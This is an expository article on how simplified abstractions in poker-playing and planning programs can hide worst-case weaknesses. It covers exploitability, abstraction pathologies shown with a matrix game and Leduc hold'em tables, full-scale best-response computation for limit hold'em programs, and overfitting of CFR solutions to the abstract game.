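# How simplified internal models create hidden failures in capable decision-makers

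## Abstract models, strategies and the measurement of worst-case weakness

In game theory and artificial intelligence, an abstraction is a smaller version of a decision problem that merges situations or leaves out actions. Programs facing very large problems usually plan in an abstraction and then act in the original problem. This often works well, but a plan that is optimal in the abstraction can be badly wrong in the original, and the error may be impossible to detect from the abstraction alone. Researchers have studied this most precisely in two-player games with hidden information, especially poker, because there they can calculate or estimate how much a strategy would lose to the opponent best able to exploit it.

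Poker also shows why programs need the smaller version. In heads-up (two-player) no-limit Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards, and five public cards are dealt in stages. Over four rounds of betting, a player may bet any whole-dollar amount from a set minimum up to everything they have left. Johanson (2013), in *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*, counted about 6.4 × 10¹⁶¹ decision points in the variant that programs have played at the Annual Computer Poker Competition since 2010. A standard solving algorithm would need about 10¹⁶² bytes of memory for that variant.

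Much of that size matters little to strategy. In 2009 the competition gave each player 400 dollars and set the big blind, the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand, at 2 dollars. The 2010 variant raised these sums to 20,000 and 100 dollars. Players still began with 200 big blinds, but the finer choice of bet sizes increased the count from about 10⁴⁸ to 10¹⁶¹. Johanson saw little benefit in distinguishing a 99-dollar bet from a 101-dollar one when each player starts with 20,000 dollars.

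### Strategies, equilibria and exploitability

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses. Play is a sequence of actions by the players and by chance, such as the deal of the cards, and every complete sequence ends in a payoff. An information set is a set of game situations that the player to move cannot tell apart because some information is hidden. For example, a poker player who holds two kings and faces a particular bet is in the same information set whatever cards the opponent has. A strategy assigns a probability to each available action at each of a player's information sets.

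A best response is the strategy that earns the most against a fixed strategy. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own. In two-player zero-sum games, the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, implies that player 1's equilibrium strategy earns on average at least a fixed amount, called the value of the game, against any opponent. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) explains that someone who plays equilibrium strategies and alternates between the two seats therefore cannot lose on average. This guarantee does not extend to games with more than two players.

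Exploitability is how much worse a strategy does against a best response than an equilibrium strategy would. Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009), in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, give a definition that for player 1 amounts to

$$\varepsilon(\sigma_1) = v^* - \min_{\sigma_2} u_1(\sigma_1, \sigma_2)$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the strategy under examination, $v^*$ the value of the game to player 1, and $u_1(\sigma_1, \sigma_2)$ player 1's average payoff when the opponent plays $\sigma_2$. The minimum runs over everything the opponent could do.

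In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, the value of the game is 0. A player who always chooses rock loses every round to an opponent who always chooses paper, so the worst case is −1 and the exploitability is 1. Choosing the three moves with equal probability has exploitability 0. If a player chooses rock half the time and the other moves a quarter of the time each, the best response is again paper, which wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so the exploitability is 0.25.

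Finding a best response is easier than finding an equilibrium, because once one player's strategy is fixed, the other faces an ordinary single-agent optimisation problem. Computers can solve this problem exactly in small games. According to Johanson, this had also become feasible by 2013 in limit hold'em, the variant with fixed bet sizes. No-limit hold'em is too large for an exact answer, so researchers use methods that find a good counter-strategy and so put a lower bound on exploitability.

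### Units

Poker researchers report exploitability as an average loss per hand, in thousandths of a stake, but they don't all use the same stake. Waugh and colleagues use millibets per hand, which are thousandths of a "small bet". They test on Leduc hold'em, a six-card form of poker that researchers use because a computer can solve it exactly. A small bet is two chips in the limit version and one chip in their no-limit version, so 100 millibets per hand means 0.2 chips in the first and 0.1 in the second. Schmid reports no-limit hold'em results in thousandths of a big blind. On that scale, a player who folds every hand loses an average of 750 per hand, because folding costs half a big blind in one seat and a whole one in the other. A program with an exploitability above 750 would therefore lose less, in the worst case, by folding every hand.

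Papers also differ in whose losses they count. The formula above measures the weakness of one player's strategy. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques*, average over the two players, and some researchers report the sum. If a pair of strategies loses 100 in the first seat and 300 in the second, its published weakness could be 100, 200, 300 or 400. Figures from one table for one game are safe to compare. To compare figures across papers, the reader has to check the stake, the averaging, and whether each number is exact or a lower bound. Even after conversion, a loss in a six-card game is a poor guide to a loss in hold'em.

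### Abstracting, solving and translating back

*Abstraction for Solving Large Incomplete-Information Games* (Sandholm, 2015), a review of the field, describes the usual three-step approach to games that are too large to solve directly. The first step is to construct a smaller game that is strategically similar to the original. An algorithm then computes an exact or approximate equilibrium of the smaller game. Finally, the program plays the original game by matching each situation it meets to one in the smaller game and acting as the solution prescribes there.

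In *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown and Sandholm (2017) call the result of the second step a blueprint, and they also use the word for any approximate solution of a whole game. A program can follow its blueprint to the end of the hand, or it can use subgame solving, which recomputes the strategy in finer detail for the part of the game that play has reached.

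The third step, translation, is hard because an opponent can make a bet that the smaller game doesn't include. In Schmid's example, an opponent bets 12,000 chips when the nearest bets in the smaller game are 10,000 and 15,000. The program has to treat the bet as one or the other, and from then on it has the wrong amount for the money at stake.

Sandholm gives two reasons to abstract besides size. A solving algorithm may need a finite list of actions where the original allows a continuous range, and some situations are too complicated to write down in full. On this view, every formal model of a real auction or negotiation is an abstraction, and anyone who uses it needs to know how a strategy computed in the model will perform in the real situation.

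### Merging situations and leaving out actions

Information abstraction merges information sets, so the program must play the same way in all the situations it has merged. Action abstraction leaves out some of the available moves, such as most of the possible bet sizes. Many poker programs use both. Each shrinks the set of strategies the solver considers, normally for the imagined opponent as well as the program, but a real opponent is not restricted in this way. As a result, refining an abstraction by adding distinctions or actions, while keeping all the existing ones, can produce a strategy that is more exploitable in the full game. Researchers call this an abstraction pathology.

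Some merging is lossless, which means that an equilibrium of the smaller game is also an equilibrium of the full one. Before any public cards appear, for example, the ace and king of spades are worth exactly as much as the ace and king of hearts. Merging such equivalent hands reduces the 1,326 possible starting hands in hold'em to 169: 13 pairs, 78 combinations of two ranks in the same suit and 78 in different suits. By Johanson's count, merging equivalent cards throughout limit hold'em reduces it from 3.2 × 10¹⁴ information sets to 1.4 × 10¹³, and researchers have since essentially solved the game at about that size. In the no-limit competition game, the same merging leaves about 2.8 × 10¹⁶⁰ information sets, which is still far too many to solve.

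Larger games therefore need lossy abstraction, which merges situations that differ. The simplest method ranks hands by strength and divides the ranking into equal groups, or buckets. More refined algorithms also look ahead, grouping hands that have similar chances of moving into each bucket of the next betting round. Libratus and Pluribus, the programs that reached superhuman strength at two-player and multi-player no-limit hold'em respectively, used abstractions of this second type.

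How much a lossy abstraction weakens a strategy depends on which situations it merges as well as how many. Kim and Sandholm tested this on a version of Kuhn poker, a one-card game with a single round of betting, which they enlarged from 3 cards to 256. They grouped the cards in several ways, solved each resulting game and measured the exploitability of the solution in the full game. Exploitability generally fell as the number of groups grew, both when they grouped cards by strength and when they used their own method, which infers from records of play which deals are similar. Adding groups did not help when they assigned cards at random, because the extra distinctions did not correspond to anything that mattered in play.

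### Decision processes and world models

Many planning problems have no opponent. The standard way to describe them is as a Markov decision process, or MDP, which dates from work by Richard Bellman in the 1950s. An MDP consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action in one state leads to each other state, and the reward for each step. A strategy, in game theorists' terms, is usually called a policy here, meaning a rule for choosing an action in every state.

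An MDP may run for ever, so planners commonly give later rewards less weight. With a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, a reward $r_t$ that arrives after $t$ steps counts for $\gamma^t r_t$, and the planner looks for the policy with the highest expected total

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

The weights $1, \gamma, \gamma^2, \ldots$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. This sum is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter to the plan, which is 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. It also determines how much small errors can add up. If a planner has the transition probabilities right but misjudges the reward by up to 0.01 at each step, its estimate of a policy's total discounted reward can be off by $0.01/(1-\gamma)$. When $\gamma$ is 0.99, that is 1, a hundred times the error in a single step. Mistakes about transitions can do more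 harm, since they also lead the planner to evaluate states that the agent will not reach.

An agent's world model is its internal model of how its environment responds to actions. A programmer can write one by hand, as with the rules of chess, or a system can learn one from recorded experience. The planner tries out courses of action in the model and carries out the one that scores best there. A world model can be coarse, merging different states into one as a poker abstraction does. A learned model can also predict results that the environment would never produce, especially off-distribution, that is, under conditions that differ from those in which the model was built or tested. Because the planner picks whatever scores highest, it tends to favour actions that score well only because the model is wrong about them, a problem called model exploitation.

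Poker abstractions are only partly comparable to world models. Sandholm regards abstraction as fundamentally harder in games than in single-agent problems such as MDPs, because a real opponent may play strategies that the model excludes. Nothing in a single-agent environment tries to exploit the agent's errors, so results from poker need separate evidence before being applied to a robot or a planning program.

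### Hidden failures

A hidden failure is a large gap between how a strategy scores inside its own model, or against ordinary opponents, and how it scores in the worst case in the real environment. This can happen even in rock-paper-scissors. If a designer simplifies the game by removing paper for both players, rock never loses, and the equilibrium is for both players to always choose it. This strategy has zero exploitability inside the model. Testing it against an opponent who picks evenly among all three moves doesn't reveal the weakness either, because always choosing rock breaks even against such a player. In the full game, however, an opponent who always plays paper beats it every round.

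Poker programs have shown similar gaps. Schmid reports tests using local best response, a method that looks only two actions ahead for a profitable reply and so can only understate a program's weakness. In the most damaging of four test settings, two strong abstraction-based programs, the 2014 version of Hyperborean and the 2016 version of Slumbot, lost about 4.7 and 4.0 big blinds per hand respectively. These losses were five to six times what the programs would have lost by folding every hand.

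Despite such numbers, these programs may still be better players than someone who always folds. Schmid points out that if one clever line of play can beat a strong chess program, that program has the same exploitability as one that always resigns, though it is clearly the better player. Exploitability measures how much a player who fully knows a strategy could win against it. An opponent without that knowledge has to find the weakness first, and may never do so.

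## Why a finer model can produce a weaker strategy

Until 2009, researchers who built poker programs generally assumed that a larger, more detailed abstraction would produce a stronger strategy. Waugh (2009), in *Abstraction in Large Extensive Games*, points out that several papers had stated this assumption and none had questioned it. The early years of the computer poker competition seemed to support it, since the winner was, roughly speaking, always the team that had solved the largest abstraction, and the field got stronger every year.

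When Waugh and colleagues directly tested the assumption that a finer abstraction produces a stronger strategy, they found that refinement could make the resulting strategy weaker. The assumption seems to follow because refinement keeps every strategy the player already had and adds new ones, so the best strategy in the larger set must be at least as good as the best in the smaller set. However, a solver computes a pair of strategies, one for each player, that are in equilibrium inside the abstraction, rather than the strategy in the set that will do best in the full game.

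### Strong and weak monotonicity

The assumption can mean several things, and Waugh and colleagues separate them. Suppose abstraction $\alpha$ refines abstraction $\beta$, and let $E(\alpha)$ and $E(\beta)$ be the sets of Nash equilibria of the two abstract games. Strong monotonicity holds for player 1 if every equilibrium strategy from the finer game is at most as exploitable as every equilibrium strategy from the coarser one:

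$$\varepsilon_1(\sigma_1^{\alpha}) \le \varepsilon_1(\sigma_1^{\beta}) \quad \text{for all } \sigma^{\alpha} \in E(\alpha),\ \sigma^{\beta} \in E(\beta)$$

Weak monotonicity compares only the best equilibrium strategy from each game:

$$\min_{\sigma \in E(\alpha)} \varepsilon_1(\sigma_1) \le \min_{\sigma \in E(\beta)} \varepsilon_1(\sigma_1)$$

People who build programs rely on the strong version. An abstract game often has many equilibria, and most solvers return whichever they reach, with no indication of how well it will do in the full game.

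Each version has two narrower forms. Player monotonicity covers only refinements of the player's own abstraction, with the modelled opponent unchanged. Opponent monotonicity covers only refinements of the modelled opponent's abstraction. Both forms also fail, even though they apply to fewer cases.

### A worked example

A small game shows how this happens. The row player chooses A or B while the column player chooses a, b, c or d. The table gives the row player's payoff, which equals the column player's loss.

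| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| **B** | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

Let $p$ be the probability that the row player chooses B. The row player's average payoff is then 7 against a, $2 + 8p$ against b, $8 - 3p$ against c and $6p$ against d. The column player will pick the column with the lowest payoff, so the row player needs the $p$ that makes the lowest payoff as high as possible. This is $p = 8/9$, where the payoffs against c and d are both 16/3, or about 5.33, and the payoffs against a and b are higher. A higher $p$ would lower the payoff against c, and a lower $p$ would lower the payoff against d, so the value of the game is about 5.33.

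Suppose a designer simplifies the game by leaving out columns c and d. Column a always gives the row player 7, and column b gives at least 7 when $p$ is at least 5/8. Every $p$ from 5/8 to 1 is therefore an equilibrium strategy in this model, but the worst cases of these strategies differ in the full game. At $p = 5/8$, the column player can choose d and hold the row player to 3.75. At $p = 8/9$, the row player's worst case is 5.33, the best possible.

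The designer then refines the model by putting column c back. The row player's guaranteed payoff is now highest at $p = 6/11$, where the lines for b and c cross, and this is the only equilibrium strategy. In the full game, column d limits its payoff to $6 \times 6/11$, or about 3.27. Every equilibrium strategy from the coarser model has a better worst case, so even weak opponent monotonicity fails.

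The model now includes the column player's best answer to B but still lacks the best answer to A. Against c, the row player gets 5 from B and 8 from A, so adding c makes B look less attractive. Against d, the row player gets 6 from B and nothing from A, which is the reason to play B most of the time. Waugh and colleagues explain that the pathology occurs because a restricted opponent cannot play the strategies that would show why the good strategy is good.

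Refining the row player's own options can do harm in a different way. Suppose the row player can use only B and the column player only c. The row player gets 5, which is also B's worst payoff in the full game. If the designer also lets the row player use A, which earns 8 against c, the equilibrium moves entirely to A. In the full game, the column player answers A with d, and the row player gets nothing. The row player's new strategy exploits a limit that the column player has only in the model. Each of the two models has a single equilibrium, so player monotonicity fails in its weak form as well as its strong one.

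| Rows in the model | Columns in the model | Equilibrium $p$ | Payoff in the model | Worst case in the full game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | a, b | 5/8 to 1 | 7 | 3.75 to 5.33 |
| A, B | a, b, c | 6/11 | 6.36 | 3.27 |
| A, B | a, b, c, d | 8/9 | 5.33 | 5.33 |
| B | c | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| A, B | c | 0 | 8 | 0 |

A designer who saw only the payoffs in the model would miss both failures. Restoring column c to the model lowers its estimate of the game's value from 7 to 6.36, closer to the true 5.33, but makes the strategy worse. Giving the row player A raises the payoff in the model from 5 to 8 but lowers the guaranteed payoff in the full game from 5 to 0.

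### Card groupings in Leduc hold'em

A game of eight numbers could be a contrived exception, so Waugh and colleagues also looked for pathologies in Leduc hold'em. Each player puts one chip into the pot and receives one card from a deck of two jacks, two queens and two kings. After a round of betting, the dealer turns up a shared card, and the players bet again. If nobody folds, a player whose card matches the shared card wins. If neither player's card matches, the higher card wins, and equal cards split the pot. In the limit version, bets are two chips in the first round and four in the second, with at most one bet and one raise per round.

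For each abstraction, they computed one equilibrium by linear programming, took the strategy of the player who acts first, and calculated its exploitability in the full game. The results are exact apart from tiny numerical errors.

Players in the abstract games can tell whether their card matches the shared card, but not which rank the shared card is. They differ in how precisely they see their own card. In the paper's notation, J.Q.K means the player can tell all three ranks apart, and JQ.K means the player can recognise a king but cannot tell a jack from a queen. FULL means no abstraction. A label such as JQ.K-J.Q.K gives the player's abstraction first and the modelled opponent's second.

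The table shows the player's exploitability in millibets per hand, where a bet is two chips.

| Player's abstraction | Opponent modelled as JQ.K | Opponent modelled as J.Q.K | Opponent modelled as FULL |
|---|---|---|---|
| JQ.K | 272.2 | 274.1 | 69.0 |
| J.Q.K | 401.3 | 359.9 | 55.2 |
| FULL | 348.9 | 491.0 | 0 |

The strategy's exploitability rises by about a third, from 272.2 when neither player can tell jacks from queens to 359.9 when both can. Competition teams normally refined both players' abstractions together as their computers and algorithms improved.

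Most of that increase comes from the player's side. With the opponent modelled as J.Q.K, refining the player's view from JQ.K to J.Q.K raises exploitability from 274.1 to 359.9, and giving the player a complete view of the cards raises it to 491.0. A player with a complete view who plans against an opponent with a coarser one is therefore about as exploitable as a player who folds every hand, whose exploitability Waugh puts at 500, averaged over the two seats. The figure for folding is slightly lower in the first seat, where even perfect play loses on average.

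In the top row, the JQ.K player, which cannot tell jacks from queens, has the same strategies to choose from in all three columns. If it assumes its opponent has the same limitation, it chooses a strategy that loses 272.2 in the worst case, compared with 69.0 if it assumes the opponent can tell all the cards apart. The player's own limitation therefore accounts for at most 69.0 of the 272.2 loss, and the rest comes from wrong assumptions about what the opponent can do.

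### Bet sizes in Leduc hold'em

The researchers found the same problem when they left out actions. In their no-limit version of the game, each player starts with 12 chips and can choose from 12 bet sizes, from a quarter of the pot to all-in. The abstract games allow up to four of these: half the pot (h), the whole pot (p), twice the pot (d) and all-in (a).

A program that plans with only some bet sizes has to translate the others into sizes it includes. Waugh and colleagues treated a missing half-pot or double-pot bet as a pot-sized bet, and if the pot-sized bet was missing too, they treated every bet as all-in. This rule makes each longer list of bets a true refinement of the shorter lists it contains. Competition programs at the time typically matched a bet to the nearest available size, which does not guarantee a refinement.

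Exploitability is again in millibets per hand, but a bet is now one chip, so these figures are not comparable with those for cards.

| Bets allowed | Both players restricted | Only the player restricted |
|---|---|---|
| all-in (a) | 238.0 | 5.7 |
| pot, all-in (pa) | 373.3 | 2.8 |
| pot, double pot, all-in (pda) | 255.4 | 0.4 |
| half pot, pot, all-in (hpa) | 185.4 | 2.8 |
| half pot, pot, double pot, all-in (hpda) | 94.0 | 0.4 |
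| all 12 sizes | 0 | 0 |

When all-in is the only bet allowed for both players (a-a), the strategy's exploitability is 238.0. Adding a pot-sized bet for both (pa-pa) raises it to 373.3. Adding a double-pot bet as well lowers it to 255.4, which is still worse than with all-in bets alone. The strategy with all four bet sizes is much better than any of these, so a refinement that weakens the strategy at one stage can be a step towards a good model.

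This time, refining the modelled opponent's options matters more. Exploitability rises from 238.0 to 246.2 if only the player gains the pot-sized bet, and to 373.3 if the modelled opponent gains it too. The matrix game suggests an explanation for each pattern. The player's new options may encourage play that exploits the model's limits, as A did, while the opponent's new options may make sound play look bad, as column c did. The tables show which side's refinement raised exploitability more, but they cannot confirm why.

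The right-hand column is far lower throughout. A player who can bet only all-in, but plans against an opponent who can use every bet size, is exploitable by 5.7. Part of the difference from 238.0 may come from translation, since a player who expects only all-in bets will react to a small bet as if it were all-in.

### Choosing the best equilibrium

A possible objection is that the finer game may have several equilibria, and the solver happened to return a weak strategy when a good one existed. This can happen in the matrix game. With only columns a and b, a solver could stop at a strategy that guarantees 3.75 or at one that guarantees 5.33.

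Waugh and colleagues tested this with a second linear program. It still requires an equilibrium strategy of the abstract game, but finds the one that loses least to an unrestricted opponent. The figures below come from the corrected version of the paper because the first printing had errors in this table.

Choosing the least exploitable equilibrium strategy in each abstract game does not remove the pathology. In the J.Q.K-J.Q.K game, that strategy is exploitable by 357.7, hardly better than the 359.9 of the one the solver first found. When neither player can tell jacks from queens, the least exploitable strategy is exploitable by 272.2. Weak monotonicity therefore fails when both abstractions become finer, and it also fails when only one does. Refining the player's abstraction alone, from JQ.K to J.Q.K against a J.Q.K opponent, raises the lowest available exploitability from 273.8 to 357.7.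 Refining the opponent's abstraction alone in the same way, against a J.Q.K player, raises it from 340.3 to 357.7.

In some other games, the choice of equilibrium matters a great deal. When the player can tell all the cards apart but the modelled opponent cannot tell queens from kings, the solver found a strategy exploitable by 345.7, while the best equilibrium strategy was exploitable by 232.9. Even the best is weaker than the strategy of a player who cannot read their own card until the shared card appears but plans against an opponent who can tell all the cards apart, which is exploitable by 219.3.

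Selecting the best equilibrium is impractical in large games because the second linear program has to represent everything the unrestricted opponent could do. Solving it takes as much work as solving a game in which only the player is abstracted.

### When refinement cannot hurt

There is one condition under which refining the player's abstraction is always safe: the modelled opponent must have no abstraction at all. This is the third theorem in the paper. Suppose that $\alpha$ refines $\beta$ and that both leave player 2 unabstracted. If $\sigma^{\alpha}$ and $\sigma^{\beta}$ are equilibria of the two abstract games, then

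$$\varepsilon_1(\sigma_1^{\alpha}) \le \varepsilon_1(\sigma_1^{\beta})$$

For the proof, let $\Sigma_1^{\alpha}$ and $\Sigma_1^{\beta}$ be the sets of strategies that the two abstractions allow player 1. Write $w(\sigma_1)$ for the worst-case payoff of a strategy $\sigma_1$ in the full game, which is its average payoff against a best response. As before, $v^*$ is the value of the full game to player 1. Then

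$$
\begin{aligned}
v^* - \varepsilon_1(\sigma_1^{\alpha}) &= w(\sigma_1^{\alpha}) \\
&= \max_{\sigma_1 \in \Sigma_1^{\alpha}} w(\sigma_1) \\
&\ge \max_{\sigma_1 \in \Sigma_1^{\beta}} w(\sigma_1) \\
&= w(\sigma_1^{\beta}) = v^* - \varepsilon_1(\sigma_1^{\beta})
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line is the definition of exploitability, rearranged. The second line uses the minimax theorem, by which an equilibrium strategy has the best worst case of all the strategies the abstraction allows. The modelled opponent can do everything the real one can, so the worst case in the model is also the worst case in the full game. The inequality holds because $\Sigma_1^{\alpha}$ contains all of $\Sigma_1^{\beta}$, and the maximum over a larger set cannot be lower. The last line repeats the first two steps for $\beta$. Subtracting $v^*$ from both ends and reversing the signs gives the result.

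The argument fails at the second line if the opponent is also abstracted. The solver then takes the minimum over a smaller set of replies, so it maximises a worst case that leaves out some of what the real opponent can do. A larger set of strategies for player 1 gives the solver more chances to find one that scores well on this wrong measure.

The second line also implies that all the equilibrium strategies a solver could return against an unabstracted opponent are equally exploitable. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) adds that they are the least exploitable strategies the player's abstraction can express. In the matrix game, a row player who has only B is guaranteed 5 against all four columns. Adding A raises this guarantee to 5.33 when the player solves against all four columns, but reduced it to 0 when the opponent was modeled as having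 only column c. The Leduc results also fit the theorem. With a FULL opponent, exploitability falls from 69.0 to 55.2 to 0 as the player's view of the cards improves.

The theorem rules out harm from refinement but does not guarantee any benefit. For example, adding the half-pot bet to the pot-sized and all-in bets leaves exploitability at 2.8, to the nearest tenth. The proof also assumes that the abstract game has perfect recall, meaning that players never forget what they knew or did earlier. Many large poker abstractions deliberately drop earlier information to save room for finer distinctions later in the hand. The computation required is a more serious obstacle, because leaving the opponent unabstracted means simplifying only one player's side of the game. Waugh and colleagues considered this typically infeasible for the large poker games of the time.

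### How common the problem is

Waugh and colleagues expected pathologies to be common in larger games because they had found many in a small one without looking for awkward cases. The small game, Leduc hold'em, is a version of Texas hold'em with fewer cards and simpler betting, which researchers had designed for other purposes. Like those used by competition teams, the abstractions grouped hands of similar strength and limited bets to a short list of sizes. Waugh describes the bet lists as hand-picked but representative of what teams chose.

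Larger abstractions could be more exploitable, yet programs that used them kept winning competitions. Waugh argues that tournaments measure something other than exploitability. Most of the strong programs played a fixed strategy and did not try to work out an opponent's weaknesses, so opponents rarely took advantage of an exploitable program. It lost money mainly through plain mistakes, meaning actions that are never better than some alternative and are sometimes worse.

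To test this, Waugh ran tournaments among 25 Leduc strategies, including many of those above, with each strategy playing both seats. Exploitability correlated only weakly with final ranking, at 0.15 when total winnings decided the order and 0.30 when the weakest strategy dropped out after each round. One strategy with an exploitability of 620, higher than that of folding every hand, finished in the middle of the field by total winnings. Another, at just under 200, came second from last in both formats. The exact equilibrium of the full game won the elimination format but came fourth on total winnings, because other strategies won more from the weak ones.

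The J.Q.K-J.Q.K strategy ranked above the JQ.K-JQ.K strategy in both tournaments, although it is more exploitable. Its exploitability averaged over both seats is 320.4, compared with 266.5 for JQ.K-JQ.K, so the pathology is not limited to the first seat. A team that judged the two abstractions by tournament results would have preferred the finer one and seen no sign that its worst case was worse.

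Waugh proposed a second measure, the domination value, which is the most a strategy can lose, beyond the value of the game, to an opponent who plays an equilibrium of the full game. It matched the tournament results much more closely, and strategies from larger abstractions tended to have lower values. One exception was the JQ.K-JQ.K strategy, which has a domination value of 25.7 millibets per hand, compared with 27.8 for the finer J.Q.K-J.Q.K strategy. The finer strategy is about 2 millibets worse on this measure, but almost 88 worse on exploitability.

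More recent work suggests that pathologies may be less common than the 2009 paper predicted. In *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall*, Fu, Yin and colleagues (2025) call the pathology "a rare phenomenon". They tested three card groupings, each finer than the last, in Numeral211 hold'em, a 40-card game with three betting rounds. The groupings distinguish 3,957, 51,228 and 62,020 kinds of hand in the last round. They solved the game twice with each grouping, once with both players abstracted and once with only one player abstracted at a time, as the 2009 theorem requires. In both cases, the coarsest grouping clearly produced the most exploitable strategies.

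In a follow-up, *KrwEmd* (2025), Fu, Yin and colleagues compared groupings from several algorithms in the same game. The ranking was the same whether or not the opponent was abstracted, and they concluded that there was no significant pathology. This evidence is indirect, since many of the groupings had the same number of classes and so could not refine one another. Kim and Sandholm found that exploitability generally fell as abstractions grew in a 13-rank version of Leduc hold'em. Their evidence is also indirect, because their method forms new clusters for each size instead of splitting the old ones, so a larger abstraction need not refine a smaller one. They too accept that pathologies "do sometimes exist".

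According to Sandholm, finer abstractions have usually produced better programs in full-size Texas hold'em. One possible reason for the difference is that the Leduc abstractions are coarser. They have at most three classes of private card, or at most four bet sizes, so a single added distinction changes a large part of the game. The Numeral211 groupings have at least 396 classes of hand in the last round. None of these experiments tests a representative sample of refinements, so they cannot show how often adding detail to a large model makes the strategy worse.

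## Overfitting to the abstract game and solving against an unrestricted opponent

Waugh and colleagues found abstraction pathologies in a six-card game. In 2009 nobody could look for them in full-size Texas hold'em, because nobody could compute a best response to a competitive program. Even heads-up limit hold'em has 9.17 × 10¹⁷ game states, and the standard method visits each of them once. At three billion states per second, computing a best response to a single strategy would take about ten years.

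In 2011, Johanson, Waugh and colleagues reduced the computation to 76 days on one processor, or just over a day on 72 processors (*Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*). They could then measure exactly how exploitable real competition programs were, and whether larger abstractions made them less exploitable. They found little sign of pathologies, but they found a second way in which a better solution to the abstract game can be a worse strategy for the full game.

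### Computing a best response at full scale

To compute a best response, a program needs the probability that the opponent reaches each point in the game with each possible hand. The standard method calculates these probabilities separately for every hand the responding player might hold. This repeats a lot of work, because the opponent cannot see the responder's cards, so the probabilities are the same whatever those cards are.

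The faster method moves through a tree of public states. A public state is everything an onlooker could see, which is the shared cards and the betting so far, and it covers up to 1,326 possible private hands for each player. The program carries down the tree a probability for each hand the opponent might hold, and brings back a value for each hand the responder might hold. Where the responder acts, the program picks the best action for each hand separately. Where the opponent acts or new cards appear, it adds up the values from the branches. The answer is the same as before, but the program looks up the opponent's strategy once instead of up to 1,326 times. The researchers estimate that this alone made the calculation about 110 times faster.

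Three other changes helped. When a hand ends, the program ranks all the possible holdings and keeps running totals instead of comparing every pair, which is 7.7 times faster. Treating hands that differ only in their suits as the same makes the tree 21.5 times smaller. The program also splits the game after the first betting round into 24,570 separate parts, which take about four and a half minutes each and can run on different processors.

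### The 2010 competition programs

Johanson and colleagues used the method on seven programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. The table gives each program's result against Rockhopper, the top-ranked one, and its exploitability, averaged over the two seats. Both are in milliblinds (thousandths of a big blind) per hand.

| Program | Result against Rockhopper | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
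| Hyperborean (IRO version) | −3 | 135 |
| Hyperborean (TBR version) | −1 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | – | 300 |
| GS6 | −37 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 | 422 |

All seven programs are less exploitable than a player who always folds (750), always calls (1,163) or always raises (3,698). Professionals think a strong player should aim to win at least 50 per hand. A perfectly informed opponent could win more than two and a half times that from even the least exploitable program.

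The researchers describe the first five programs as having similar tournament results, although GS6 lost noticeably more than the others. The first four were within 7 milliblinds of each other against Rockhopper, yet the most exploitable of them could lose more than twice as much as the least exploitable. PULPO had an exploitability of 399, but it lost only 9 milliblinds per hand to Rockhopper and won the competition's other event, which rewarded total winnings. Its designers had deliberately accepted larger worst-case losses in return for better results against weak opponents.

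### Larger abstractions in limit hold'em

The researchers then measured more than three dozen strategies and found that, unlike in Leduc hold'em, finer abstractions mostly did not lead to more exploitable play. The University of Alberta's own entries became steadily less exploitable over four years as its abstractions grew. Strategies also became less exploitable within each of four methods of grouping hands when the researchers increased only the number of groups.

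Two of these comparisons involved strict refinements, the case in which Waugh and colleagues had found pathologies. One abstraction sorted hands into five groups in each round and the other into six, and the refined versions split every group in two. Both refinements lowered exploitability a little. Johanson and colleagues concluded that pathologies did not seem common in abstractions of the type and size that limit hold'em programs used.

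This is good evidence about the overall trend, but two strict refinements are a small sample, and both were large steps. In Leduc hold'em, moving from one bet size to four would also have looked like progress, because it skips the harmful step from one size to two. A team that doubles its number of groups each year could miss similar setbacks.

### Overfitting

Many competition teams solved their abstractions with counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR). This algorithm starts with an arbitrary strategy for each player and improves both over many iterations. In each iteration, it calculates how much better each action would have done than the current strategy at every information set, and moves probability towards the actions that would have earned more. The average of each player's strategies across iterations approaches an equilibrium of the game the algorithm is solving.

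When that game is an abstraction, exploitability inside it keeps falling, but exploitability in the full game falls at first and then slowly rises. The researchers called this a form of overfitting, which in machine learning means that a system keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on new data.

*Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games* (Johanson, Bard and colleagues, 2012) reports results for two abstractions of almost the same size. The first sorts hands into ten groups per round, as Hyperborean did in one event in 2007. Its strategy's exploitability in the full game fell to 277 milliblinds per hand after 45 minutes on a 48-core computer, then rose to 305. The second uses 9,000 groups and drops information from earlier rounds. Its strategy's exploitability fell to 241 within the first hour, then rose to 289. Computing past the low point therefore made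 the two strategies more exploitable, by 28 and 48 milliblinds per hand.

The matrix game with rows A and B shows how this can happen. Suppose the model leaves out every column except c, against which A earns 8 and B earns 5. A solver that starts with B and gradually moves towards A keeps improving in the model. But the best strategy in the full game plays B with probability 8/9, so the solver passes it early on and then moves further away from it.

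| Probability of B | Exploitability in the model | Exploitability in the full game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 8/9 | 2.67 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1.5 | 2.33 |
| 0 | 0 | 5.33 |

The middle column falls steadily, so it doesn't show when to stop. Stopping at the right moment in a real game would require measuring exploitability in the full game repeatedly, and each measurement takes 76 processor-days in limit hold'em.

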